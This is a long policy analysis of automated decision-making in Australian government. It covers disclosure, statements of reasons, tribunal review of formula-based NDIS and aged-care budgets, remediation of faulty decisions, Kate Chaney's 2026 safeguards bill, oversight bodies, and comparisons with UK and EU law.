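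The OAIC did not ask the agencies what they used, and some may never have exercised their powers, so these figures don't show that 19 agencies were hiding something. But the OAIC did find outside evidence of undisclosed use. One regulator's website stated that it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may well have been true, but it would have misled a reader who wanted to know about automation.

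In July 2026, the regulator changed its guidelines to make clear that operational information includes automated decision-making. Under the OAIC's *Part 13 Information Publication Scheme* (2026), agencies should publish the law that authorises the automation, the kinds of decisions involved, and whether the system follows rules or uses machine learning. They can often comply by linking to their privacy policy.

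The guidelines also drop the OAIC's January recommendation that every agency with a power to use ADM publish whether it does so. Under the guidelines, an agency that doesn't use the power need not mention it, so a person who finds nothing on its website can't tell whether it has no automation or has failed to disclose it. The agency could remove the doubt by publishing one sentence: "We do not use computer programs to make decisions under this Act."

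### AI transparency statements and the draft privacy bill

The AI transparency statements that agencies must publish are even less use to Nadia, since her refusal came from fixed rules. The federal standard requires only a high-level overview, and the 110 statements that Weatherall and colleagues examined varied in how much they disclosed. A tracker run by the ANU School of Cybernetics marks the OAIC's *Our AI transparency statement* (2025) as shared with one other agency, apparently because the two used the same text. Shared wording gives readers less reason to believe that each agency examined its own systems, although two agencies that use no AI could honestly publish identical statements.

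In that version, the OAIC said it did not use AI for any of its functions. By 23 October 2026, it had rewritten the statement, according to AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*, which uses a language model to compare versions. The new statement disclosed several uses of AI, including summarising material in regulatory and case management. It also named responsible officials and ruled out using AI to make statutory or administrative decisions. It is much more informative, although its "last updated" date was still the placeholder "XXXXX".

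The draft privacy legislation that Rowland released on 31 August does not appear to fill these gaps. The Australian Government listed its main measures as a fair and reasonable test for handling personal information, stronger consent, limits on trading in data, and a right to have large digital platforms erase it. None of these would entitle Nadia to a notice, an explanation or a human decision. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia's Privacy Act reforms* lists similar proposals, none of which is an ADM right, and Johnson Winter Slattery's *Second tranche of Australian Privacy Act reform exposure draft legislation* treats the privacy-policy duty as part of the 2024 reforms. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* consultation page describes the draft as subject to further consideration. The government could therefore still add an ADM right, but it has so far left that question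 to the ADM framework.

The most useful notice would be two sentences in the refusal letter: "A computer program made this decision. No officer checked it." An agency could add them to its template without waiting for a new law.

### Understanding the reason

Australian common law imposes no general duty on officials to give reasons, as the High Court held in *Public Service Board of NSW v Osmond* in 1986, but legislation gives people a right to reasons for many decisions. Under section 13 of the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, a person who could challenge a decision under that Act can usually ask for a written statement of reasons, and the agency normally has 28 days to provide it. The statement must set out the findings on the important facts, refer to the evidence for them and give the reasons for the decision. People who can apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal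 have a similar right.

Neither right depends on whether a person or a program made the decision. But Nadia has to know that she can ask, and Parliament has excluded some decisions. Other Acts have their own rules about notices, and an Act may require a notice of the result but not an explanation of it, as with the home-care funding levels.

In *Wingfoot v Kocak*, a 2013 case about a medical panel in Victoria, the High Court held that the panel's statement had to explain the actual path of reasoning by which it reached its opinion. That is also a good standard for automated decisions. For a rules-based system, the path is the facts the program received, the version of each rule it applied, and the result of each step. The agency should save these when it makes the decision. If it waits for a request for reasons, the data or the code may have changed, and an officer may explain a different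 calculation. A language model asked to write reasons afterwards could produce a fluent explanation unrelated to how the program decided.

Nadia's agency could send her this letter:

> You do not meet the income requirements for the housing payment. We made this decision under the Act, using the information available to us. You may ask for a review.

Every sentence is true, but the letter gives her nothing to check. She knows she earned only $640, so she might assume that she had misunderstood the rules. An adequate letter would be longer:

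> We refused your claim of 3 March because our records show that you earned more than $1,000 between 16 February and 1 March. The limit is in section 12 of the Act. A computer program added $640 from Harbour Bakery and $640 from HB Foods Pty Ltd and got $1,280. No officer checked this decision. If an amount is wrong, or if both amounts are for the same job, you can call us or send a payslip. An officer who can change the decision will look at it. You can ask for a free review until 14 April. If we were wrong, we will pay you from 3 March.

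Nadia can now see the mistake, even though the letter doesn't describe the software or explain how employer names are matched. The figures matter most, because she knows more about her own job than the agency does.

The OAIC's issues paper summarises a longer list, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, of things to explain about AI decisions. The list covers the reasons for the decision, who is responsible, the data used, and the steps taken on fairness, accuracy and wider effects. The first three belong in Nadia's letter, and an agency can put the rest on its website because they concern the system as a whole.

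The UK regulator has also advised organisations to check that people understand what they are told. An agency could do this by giving a draft letter with a planted mistake to 20 people who receive similar payments. If only three find the mistake, the letter needs rewriting, even if the agency's lawyers are satisfied with it.

### Reasons for keeping things secret

Agencies' worry that people will use explanations to cheat is a weak reason to hide a rule that is already in an Act. Publishing a $1,000 income limit doesn't help anyone lie about their income more convincingly, and people need to know the limit to decide whether to apply. The worry is more reasonable for a fraud score, because if an agency revealed that a cash deposit over $5,000 added ten points, some people would deposit $4,900 instead.

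An agency can keep the score's threshold and points secret and still tell a woman that it is concerned about a deposit of $6,200 on 8 May. Procedural fairness will usually require the agency to tell her this before it cancels her payment. She can then explain that the money came from selling her car, even though she doesn't know how the score works.

The Freedom of Information Act gives agencies a reason to publish their operational information. Under section 10, an agency must not disadvantage someone through operational information that it should have published but did not, if the person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about it. The OAIC gives the example of a closing date that appears only in an unpublished document. If a program rejected every claim lodged after such a date, the agency might be unable to rely on the deadline. Section 10 would not help Nadia, because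 knowing about the double counting in advance would not have changed what she earned.

Commercial secrecy hinders outside experts more than individuals. The explanatory material for the privacy duty excludes commercial-in-confidence information, and agencies don't have to publish trade secrets under the Freedom of Information Act. But two lines of Nadia's own pay data are not a supplier's trade secret. When a company runs the software, the agency is still responsible for explaining the decision, so its contract should give it access to the inputs, rules and logs.

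Holmes also wanted independent experts to be able to examine the algorithms. The July guidelines usually don't require agencies to publish them, partly because technical details may not help the public understand a decision. Those details may not help Nadia, but a programmer who read the matching rule might have found the double counting before it affected her. Agencies have little reason to withhold code that only applies the Act. For fraud detection code, an agency could give outside experts confidential access and publish their findings.

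Giving reasons is harder when a model is opaque, because the agency may not know why the model produced a result. A *counterfactual* explanation can partly help by describing a change that would have altered the result, for example that the model would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been $200 higher. This can help the applicant decide what to do next, but it doesn't show that income was a lawful or sensible reason for refusing her, and other changes might have had the same effect.

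An official can make findings that a court can test against the evidence and the Act. This is true even though, as supporters of such models can fairly point out, officials don't always know their own motives. If nobody at an agency can state the facts that justified a refusal, the agency can't give a proper statement of reasons. It should then use the model only to sort cases or, where the law allows, to approve them, and leave refusals to an official who makes her own findings.

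### Getting the decision reconsidered

Most people start by asking the agency to review the decision. This helps Nadia only if the reviewer questions the inputs. Someone who enters the same two employers into the same program will get $1,280 again and may say the original decision was confirmed. The reviewer should start with Nadia's payslip, work out the answer independently, and have the power to change the result.

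If the agency still refuses, Nadia may be able to go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. The tribunal needs the agency's reasons and the relevant documents, so the saved calculation would be useful here too. The tribunal would see one employer and one payment of $640, and could replace the refusal with an approval.

Review is more difficult when the law itself makes the result depend on an assessment and a formula. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) is the most important example. Under its original rules, an official decides which supports are "reasonable and necessary" for a person with disability and funds them. In 2024, Parliament changed the Act to allow a different process, which the government plans to use for many participants:

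1. An assessor interviews the person, using a structured questionnaire called I-CAN, and reports on their need for support.
2. A method set out in a legislative instrument converts the assessment into a budget.
3. An official approves a plan containing that budget.

The Medical Republic's *Automated decision-making transparency slammed by OAIC* named I-CAN and the IAT as tools that the public needs to have explained better.

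Under the Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024, the tribunal normally has the powers of the original decision-maker. It can affirm a decision, vary it, or set it aside. If it sets the decision aside, it can make a new one itself or send the case back with orders or recommendations. This general law doesn't support critics' claim that the tribunal will only be able to send a disputed budget back for the process to be run again.

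But the tribunal must also apply the same law as the original decision-maker. If that law fixes the budget by a formula, the tribunal can't choose a larger amount because it seems fairer. What it can do depends on what went wrong, as these invented cases show:

| Problem | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| The agency used the wrong figure from the instrument | The tribunal can correct the calculation and substitute the right budget |
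| The assessor recorded that a man can get out of bed alone, but he can't | He probably needs a new or corrected assessment before anyone can recalculate the budget |
| The assessment and calculation are correct, but the budget doesn't cover the help he needs | The tribunal has no obvious way to increase it |

The claim is therefore too broad, but it is nearly true of the second problem, which may well be the most common. Even a new assessment wouldn't help with the third. The man would have to persuade a court that the instrument was invalid, or persuade the government to change it. Anyone advising him should also check the version of the NDIS Act in force on the date of his decision, because Parliament can narrow the tribunal's usual powers for a particular scheme.

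Defenders of the formula argue that letting tribunal members pick their own figures would bring back the inconsistency it was meant to remove. People who can afford lawyers and specialist reports would probably gain most. This is a good reason to have a common method but a much weaker reason to rule out every exception. A tribunal could have a limited power to depart from the formula when the evidence shows that the budget leaves out an essential support. It could publish its reasons, and the government could use them to improve the method.

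If the tribunal does send a case back, it should specify what has to change, because the same assessor could respond to an order to "reassess" by asking the same questions. For example, requiring the assessor to consider an occupational therapist's evidence about getting out of bed would at least address the mistake. The agency should also set a deadline and continue the existing support until the second assessment is done, since the person still needs help every morning.

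### Correcting the error for everyone else

When Nadia wins, the agency knows that its program can count one job twice. It should stop automatic refusals that depend on matching employer names, then search for every earlier decision affected by the fault. If it only paid her and closed the file, it would repeat what DHS did with successful Robodebt appeals.

The search has to start from the right description of the problem. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework for job seekers, for example, DEWR paused the unlawful payment cancellations that had affected 964 people, but the software then wrongly cancelled another 45 people's payments under a different section.

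A search for "cancellations under section 42AF(2)" would have found the 964 but missed the 45. A search for every place where the software cancels a payment without an official deciding to would have been more likely to find both groups. Programmers can list those places in the code, lawyers can list every provision that requires a decision, and the two lists should match.

The agency should then test the search by checking a random sample of the cases that the search did not return. In Nadia's case, the search might look for two employers with the same business number and miss employers whose number is blank. If staff check 400 refusals that the search did not return and find several cases of double counting, they need to widen the search and sample again.

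An error is fairly simple to fix when the law gives one correct answer. The agency can count each job once, recalculate every affected claim and pay the people who qualify. Officers should check some of the new results by hand, because the corrected program could also be faulty. The agency can leave refusals in place for people whose recalculated income is still above $1,000, but it should tell them that the figure in their earlier letter was wrong.

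The 964 cancellations are harder to repair because no calculation can establish what an official would have decided. One approach is to reconsider each case as it stood at the time. This respects the official's discretion, but it requires people to explain why they missed an appointment up to four years ago, even though the department failed to ask them then. The other approach is to restore the lost money to everyone, including some people whose payments an official could lawfully have cancelled.

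A rough calculation supports the second approach. Assuming an invented figure of $800 a fortnight, a four-week wait cost each person $1,600, or about $1.54 million for all 964 people. Some would have lost more because they had to apply again before payments resumed. If reconsidering each case took $500 worth of an officer's and a lawyer's time, the agency would spend almost a third of the $1.54 million identifying people it need not repay. It would also ask people to relive a period when they had no income. Individual reconsideration might be more reasonable if the payments were much larger or if officials nearly always exercised the discretion against the person.

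People shouldn't have to apply for the money. Many won't know that the cancellation was unlawful, and those who had the most trouble answering the agency's earlier letters are the least likely to answer another. The agency can pay into an account it has recently used, then write to explain the payment. If it can't reach someone, it should try other contact details and community organisations. It should pay the estates of those who have died.

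Wrongly cancelling a payment may also have ended a concession card, affected a family payment or led another system to create a debt, and restoring the payment doesn't undo all of these effects. The agency should trace which other records used the wrong result and correct them too. Someone who was evicted or had to borrow at high interest may need compensation as well as the missed payment. The federal scheme for loss caused by defective administration can provide this, but it is discretionary and normally requires a claim, so the letter should explain how to make one.

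The same search may uncover mistakes in people's favour. If the agency corrected these by sending thousands of debt notices, people would have to repay money because of a fault they could not have seen. Social security law already requires or allows officials to waive some debts caused by government errors. The agency should consider waiver before it sends any notice, and an official should approve the approach for the whole group.

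The double-counted job should become a permanent test case that the program must pass before every update. The agency should also publish how many decisions it searched, how many were wrong, how many people it has repaid and how many it still can't find. The number of letters sent is a poor substitute for these figures, because some will have gone to old addresses.

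## Making agencies comply

Robodebt broke a law already in force, and it still ran for more than four years. A framework could require every check described so far and fail in the same way. Compliance depends heavily on who can find out that an agency has skipped a check and what happens to the agency afterwards.

### A statute, a binding policy or guidance

The government has not settled the framework's legal form, and the options differ mainly in who can enforce them.

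| | Statute | Binding code or policy | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce it | Courts, when someone affected sues, and any regulator the Act names | The minister or agency that issued it, and the head of each agency | Nobody |
| What a breach leads to | Whatever the Act provides, from an invalid decision to a bare finding of unlawfulness | Instructions from above, or discipline for staff | Criticism, for example from the Ombudsman |
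| How fast it can change | Months or years | Weeks or months | Days or weeks |
| Cost to agencies | Highest, since they can't skip a duty and need legal advice on it | Moderate | Low, since they can ignore it |

If the framework required agencies to test a system's accuracy before launch, and the agency that refused Nadia's housing claim had never done so, she could normally ask a court to enforce the requirement only if it were in a statute or in rules made under one. The heads of federal departments have a legal duty to govern consistently with government policy, but a claimant normally can't sue over a breach of that duty.

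In *Project Blue Sky v Australian Broadcasting Authority* (1998), the High Court held that a decision made in breach of a statute is void only if Parliament intended a breach to have that effect. Either outcome can cause problems. For example, an agency might launch a program without a compulsory risk assessment, and the program might make 100,000 decisions, 80,000 of them correct approvals. If every decision is void, 80,000 people have received money without legal authority because the agency didn't do the assessment. If every decision stands, a court can declare that the agency acted unlawfully, but this doesn't directly help the people who were wrongly refused.

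Parliament can avoid the problem by setting a separate consequence for breaching each duty. An agency that had not done a risk assessment could have to suspend the program until it did one. If it failed to tell someone that a computer had decided her claim, the time limit for seeking review might not start. If the bill doesn't specify the consequences, the courts will have to decide them, and agencies may wait years for an answer.

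A statutory duty does not guarantee compliance either. More than three years after Parliament required a Digital Protections Framework for job seekers, it was still not in place, and nobody with the power to insist on it had done so.

The case for a policy or guidance is that software changes faster than Parliament can legislate. A rule written for today's language models could be useless in two years. But a body that can quickly update its own rules can also weaken them, as the Office of Parliamentary Counsel did in March when it cut back its drafting advice.

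Parliament could pass a short Act that sets the main duties and lets a minister fill in the technical detail through rules that either house can disallow. Courts could enforce both the Act and the rules, and the minister could update the test methods without a new bill. But the Act may leave so much to the rules that its main duties have little content.

The cost to agencies depends more on what the duties are than on whether a statute or guidance imposes them. A hypothetical agency with 40 automated systems that spent half a day screening each one and 30 days fully assessing each of the eight riskiest would need 260 working days (20 + 240), a little more than a year's work for one officer. A statute would add the cost of legal advice and some court cases. Guidance looks cheaper mainly because an agency may choose not to do the work, but skipping it can be expensive, as Robodebt showed.

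### Kate Chaney's bill

The most developed proposal for a statute is the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026, which Kate Chaney, the independent MP for Curtin, introduced on 7 September 2026. She promised "one standard for the whole of government" in her statement that day, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*. The bill is meant to implement both of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations on automation, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*.

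OPAX has published a machine-written summary of the bill, with a warning that such summaries can contain errors. On that summary, the bill covers "significant automated administrative action" by federal bodies and would:

- prohibit unlawful automation, and generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with specified exceptions
- require a risk assessment before an agency automates an action that the bill covers
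- require agencies to notify the people affected and give them a meaningful explanation
- require that a human can override the result in high-risk uses
- preserve people's existing avenues for review
- create a public register of systems
- let the Commonwealth Ombudsman review and audit them.

Agencies would still need authority in another Act to automate decisions, and the bill would regulate how they used that authority.

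"Administrative action" can include steps that come before a decision, so coverage is wide in that respect. The word "significant" is meant to exclude trivial steps, which partly addresses the Attorney-General's Department's concern about cost. Whether a fraud score is covered would depend on how much weight the courts gave to the burden of being investigated.

Chaney's limit on automating discretion is stricter than the present law, under which Parliament can authorise such automation and the courts haven't settled what happens when an Act is unclear. But a general Act can't bind later Parliaments, so if a later disability or migration Act expressly let a computer exercise a discretion, that Act would normally prevail. The limit would still be useful, because ministers would have to ask Parliament openly for the exception.

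It would probably do little about the home-care assessment tool, because aged-care law gives officials no discretion over the funding level. The override requirement would matter more, since setting a frail person's level of care is clearly a high-risk use, but it would have to be reconciled with the Aged Care Act.

Chaney (2026) set out the thinking behind the bill in a March policy paper, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*. She treated a use as potentially high-risk if it significantly affects someone's rights, is very complex or has minimal human oversight. For high-risk uses she wanted a rapid internal review, and then an external reviewer who could remake the decision instead of ordering another run of the tool. She accepted that some low-risk uses might need no right of review, because a flood of requests would burden agencies.

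The paper's proposals are more detailed than the summary of the bill, and may not be in the bill itself. Chaney wanted agencies to publish the weights each system uses and the results of tests done before launch. She allowed exceptions where a tool is commercially confidential or where people could use the information to game it, but wanted these kept to a minimum. Publishing test results is probably the most valuable proposal, because DHS found it easy to ignore an internal test of Robodebt.

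Administrative law currently requires agencies to explain only some of their decisions, so Chaney's statement in the paper that it requires them to explain their decisions is too broad. A clear duty to explain would therefore add more than the paper suggests.

The summary lists no penalty for breaking the rules, and the March paper proposed none. Chaney relied instead on independent oversight, which she called one of the most important requirements because it "ensures the rules actually apply". Putting oversight first is reasonable, but auditors will also need to know whether an agency must stop using a system if it never did the risk assessment.

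### The survey and the government's reply

Chaney also surveyed her electorate and received 761 responses. More than 80 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with the government using automated systems to help make decisions, and nearly 80 per cent supported mandatory rules in legislation. The paper gives these approximate figures for particular safeguards:

| Safeguard | Support |
|---|---|
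| Telling people that ADM was used | Nearly 85% |
| A meaningful explanation | Nearly 85% |
| Human oversight of all decisions | Nearly 85% |
| An opportunity for review | Nearly 85% |
| Regular monitoring and testing | Nearly 80% |
| Independent oversight | Nearly 80% |
| Risk assessment before use | Nearly 75% |
| Publishing how each system works | Nearly 65% |

These are the views of people in one Perth electorate who answered their MP's survey, not of a national sample. People who answer questions about automated decisions probably worry about them more than their neighbours do, so the margin of error for a random sample of 761 people (about three points either way on a result of 80 per cent) does not apply.

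The differences in support between measures are more informative than the overall level of support. Support was lowest for publishing how systems work and highest for safeguards people would notice in their own cases. Nearly 85 per cent of respondents wanted human oversight of every decision, which is more than the bill would require, and the rest wanted it for complex decisions. Either no respondent opposed human oversight or the survey did not offer that option.

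The government is unlikely to support Kate Chaney's bill because it is developing its own safeguards, according to *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), Chaney's summary of a news story. A spokesperson for Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said the department was continuing consultations so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable". Chaney responded by offering her bill as an example of how to do this. Her concern about the pace is reasonable, since the department closed its public consultation in January 2025.

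OPAX lists no votes on the bill and no stage after its second reading on 7 September. The bill can't pass without Labor's support. For now, its practical value is as a draft to compare with whatever Rowland produces.

Publicity for the bill also misreported the Information Commissioner's count of agencies. Chaney's summary and the Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* both report that 23 or more agencies use ADM, and the summary adds that only four disclosed it. The Commissioner had counted agencies with the *power* to use ADM, whether or not they used it. A public register would show how many do.

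### Is more law needed?

In its March reply to the Senate committee, the Australian Government promised new legislation for automated decision-making (ADM) in government services. It treated ADM separately from AI in general, for which it considers existing law mostly enough. It stated that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, including privacy, administrative and anti-discrimination law.

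Someone could still argue that another Act would only have given officials more forms to complete, because the conduct was already illegal. Social security law never allowed officials to invent a person's fortnightly income, and the Federal Court said so as soon as a case reached judgment. The cancellations affecting 964 job seekers were also unlawful under an existing Act.

Robodebt ran for years before a court ruled on it. Chaney concluded that it was illegal all along, but that nobody identified or corrected this because there was no proper independent oversight. That is not quite right, because several lawyers and at least one tribunal member did identify the problem. They had no power to stop the scheme, which supports the case for a stronger auditor more than the case for many new duties.

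Other failures show gaps in the law itself. The home-care tool has a legal basis. No general rule requires that an official be able to correct it or that an agency tell people a program decided their case, so an auditor could only report that the agency had complied.

Groups representing the people affected want binding rules soon. Patricia Sparrow, chief executive of the Council on the Ageing, objected to governments automating important decisions now while "promising to work out the rules tomorrow". She wanted people to be able to reach a real person with authority to change the result. Ross Joyce of the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations wanted "a meaningful right to human review" and was particularly concerned about standardised assessments in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS).

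The independent MP Monique Ryan, who seconded the bill, objected to relying on averages in health and disability because there is "no such thing as an average patient". Any funding rule has to generalise to some extent, even one that a person applies from a manual, so her objection is strongest against a rule with no exceptions.

The dispute over legal form has already arisen in the NDIS. In June, UTS (2026), home of the Human Technology Institute, criticised a government bill that would let a computer decide people's support needs and access to funding. The bill required the government to introduce guidance on the process but did not specify what it had to contain. UTS argued that such choices "cannot be left up to the Minister or CEO of the day" without strong legal guardrails. It also objected that the bill removed the usual internal review by a more senior officer for automated decisions.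 A critic quoted in iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* also complained that automated NDIS decisions would be harder to review.

The legal form of a safeguard matters. A minister could satisfy a requirement to issue guidance with two pages of general principles and replace them a year later. If the bill itself required a named official to be able to change a result, only Parliament could remove that protection.

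The public-sector union wants to halt complex ADM until safeguards exist. This is simple enough for systems that agencies haven't launched, and it gives the government a reason to finish the framework. Halting a system already in use is much harder. Switching off the aged-care tool without enough trained staff to replace it could leave frail people waiting even longer for any help. A narrower halt might stop only automated refusals and reductions while approvals continued. For home care, this too would require a change in the law, because officials would need the power to choose a level themselves.

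Chaney made the opposite complaint, that the government repairs one system at a time. She said its planned aged-care fix would apply only to "clearly incorrect" cases and "only in aged care". A general Act would avoid this problem, but it would have to suit both Medicare rebates and disability budgets, so nearly every proposal sorts systems by risk.

### Who could audit agencies

The government has promised only to consider the monitoring body described in the royal commission's recommendation 17.2, but several existing bodies can already examine part of what agencies do.

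| Body | What it can examine | Can it demand evidence? | Can it order a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Agencies' administrative actions, automated or not | Yes, including sworn testimony | No |
| Auditor-General | How well agencies run their programs | Yes, including sworn testimony | No |
| Information Commissioner | Use of personal information, and what agencies publish | Yes | Yes, for breaches of privacy law |
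| Digital Transformation Agency | Uses of AI under the federal AI policy | Only what the policy requires agencies to report | No |
| AI Safety Institute | Advanced AI models | No regulatory powers | No |

The Ombudsman is the most natural choice to audit automated decisions. The office can start an investigation without a complaint, its remit doesn't depend on whether a system uses AI, and it has recent experience with job seekers' penalties and the home-care tool. Its reports can embarrass a department into acting, but the office can't force a department to act, as the response to its home-care findings showed.

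Robodebt also showed that a power to demand evidence is not enough. A senior official misled the Ombudsman's office in 2017, and investigators can demand only what they know to ask for. If the office had drawn 200 debts at random and obtained the payslips, it would have depended much less on the department's account.

The Auditor-General is independent of the government, chooses which programs to audit and reports to Parliament. Performance audits are a good way to find out, for example, whether an agency tested a system before launch and who approved it. The audit office has already examined the aged-care assessment system. But audits are occasional, and one published two years after launch will come too late for many of the people affected.

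The Information Commissioner is the only body in the table that can make an order a court will enforce. Privacy law requires agencies to take reasonable steps to ensure the personal information they use is accurate, so the Commissioner might be able to act over Nadia's double-counted pay. But if the facts about an older woman are accurate and the formula gives her too little care, there may be no breach of privacy law. The Commissioner's new transparency duty has a similar limit, because an agency can accurately describe a bad system in its privacy policy.

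The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) receives agencies' AI registers, so it will know more than any outsider about where they use AI. But it is also a government agency that advises other agencies on adopting technology, which makes it a poor independent auditor. Chaney's paper also questions whether the DTA ensures that agencies comply with the policy.

The newer AI bodies would do little to make agencies comply. The AI Safety Institute, which has $29.8 million in Australian Government funding over four years, will test advanced models and help regulators keep up, but it "will not be a regulator". The plan that created the Office of AI in July doesn't cover how agencies make decisions. An AI safety regulator, proposed in November 2026, would not cover rules-based systems if its powers were limited to AI.

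That leaves a choice between expanding the Ombudsman's office, as Chaney proposes, and creating a specialist body. A new body could hire statisticians and programmers from the start and would have no other work. But it would take time to set up, and people with a complaint would have one more office to choose from. The United Kingdom's experience gives some reason for caution about adding regulators. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026 by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes UK law on AI as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them. The committee warned that people harmed by AI could get no redress because of gaps between regulators.

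Staffing may matter more than the choice of body. If a thorough audit takes four people six months, a team of ten could finish about five a year. One audit for each of the 46 pieces of legislation with ADM provisions would take that team about nine years, and some of those Acts may support several systems. An auditor would have to start with the riskiest systems and rely on agencies to test the rest, checking a sample of their tests. Chaney noted that limited resources already make the Ombudsman's oversight a very limited safeguard.

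None of the bodies in the table has a general power to suspend a faulty program. A court can stop one, but somebody has to bring a case first. Giving an auditor that power would need care, since an order to stop a payment system could leave people without income. To avoid this, the order could stop only adverse decisions, or require officials rather than the program to make them.

### The UK's move away from a general ban

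Until February 2026, both the UK and the European Union (EU) started from a ban on solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The UK has mostly abandoned that ban. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's data protection law with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox described the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

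Under the UK's reforms, an organisation that makes a significant automated decision about someone must tell them about it, let them make representations, offer meaningful human intervention and let them contest the result. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* lists these safeguards and notes that ministers can specify by regulation which decisions are significant, and can vary or expand the safeguards. Ministers can therefore adapt the law quickly, but this also lets the government, one of the biggest users of automated decisions, decide part of the law's scope.

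The old approach still partly applies to sensitive information such as health data, where the conditions for relying on automation alone are stricter. Disability and care assessments depend heavily on health data, so an agency would usually need a specific legal basis to automate them.

Under the UK rules, Nadia would get a notice and access to a person who could look at her refused claim again. Australian federal law gives her no general right to either. The UK rules might also cover the home-care tool. An official signs each result, but signing without any power to change the result is hard to call meaningful involvement. If another Act fixed the result by formula, though, a right to human intervention probably wouldn't let the official depart from it.

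The UK is also adding a code beneath the statute. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require its privacy regulator to prepare a code on AI and automated decisions, which was expected to be published later in the year, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026). Courts must take such codes into account where they are relevant, but failing to follow one is not in itself unlawful. Ayres's code of practice could work in the same way if Australia's Parliament gave it a similar status.

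### The EU's ban and its AI Act

The EU has kept its default ban in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, with exceptions for decisions that are needed for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by law with suitable safeguards. Public agencies mostly rely on the last exception. In practice this resembles Australia's position, because an Australian agency also needs legislation before a computer can make a decision under an Act. The main difference is that EU law requires the authorising legislation to contain safeguards, whereas an Australian Act can be valid without them.

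The EU's courts have also made the ban harder to avoid. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An agency therefore can't be sure of avoiding the ban by having someone click "approve" at the end. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court's 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* strengthened people's right to a genuine explanation and held that a complex description of an algorithm is not enough by itself. Neither the first letter Nadia received nor a printout of the code would meet that standard.

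Hogan Lovells doesn't expect the EU to follow the UK. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus may clarify the rules on automated decisions, but regulators are moving towards more detailed explanations. The Dutch privacy authority, for instance, published draft guidance on the right to an explanation in April 2026.

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, check the quality of the data and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public authorities must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it.

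The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its duties on high-risk systems and gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the 2026 date to December 2027 at the latest. A long transition is easier for agencies, but it means that the systems already deciding people's benefits stay outside the rules the longest.

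The AI Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would not have covered Robodebt's averaging and would not cover the home-care tool. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exclusion and could apply to both. Each law lets member states decide whether and how much their public authorities can be fined, so the same breach could bring an agency a large fine in one country and none in another.
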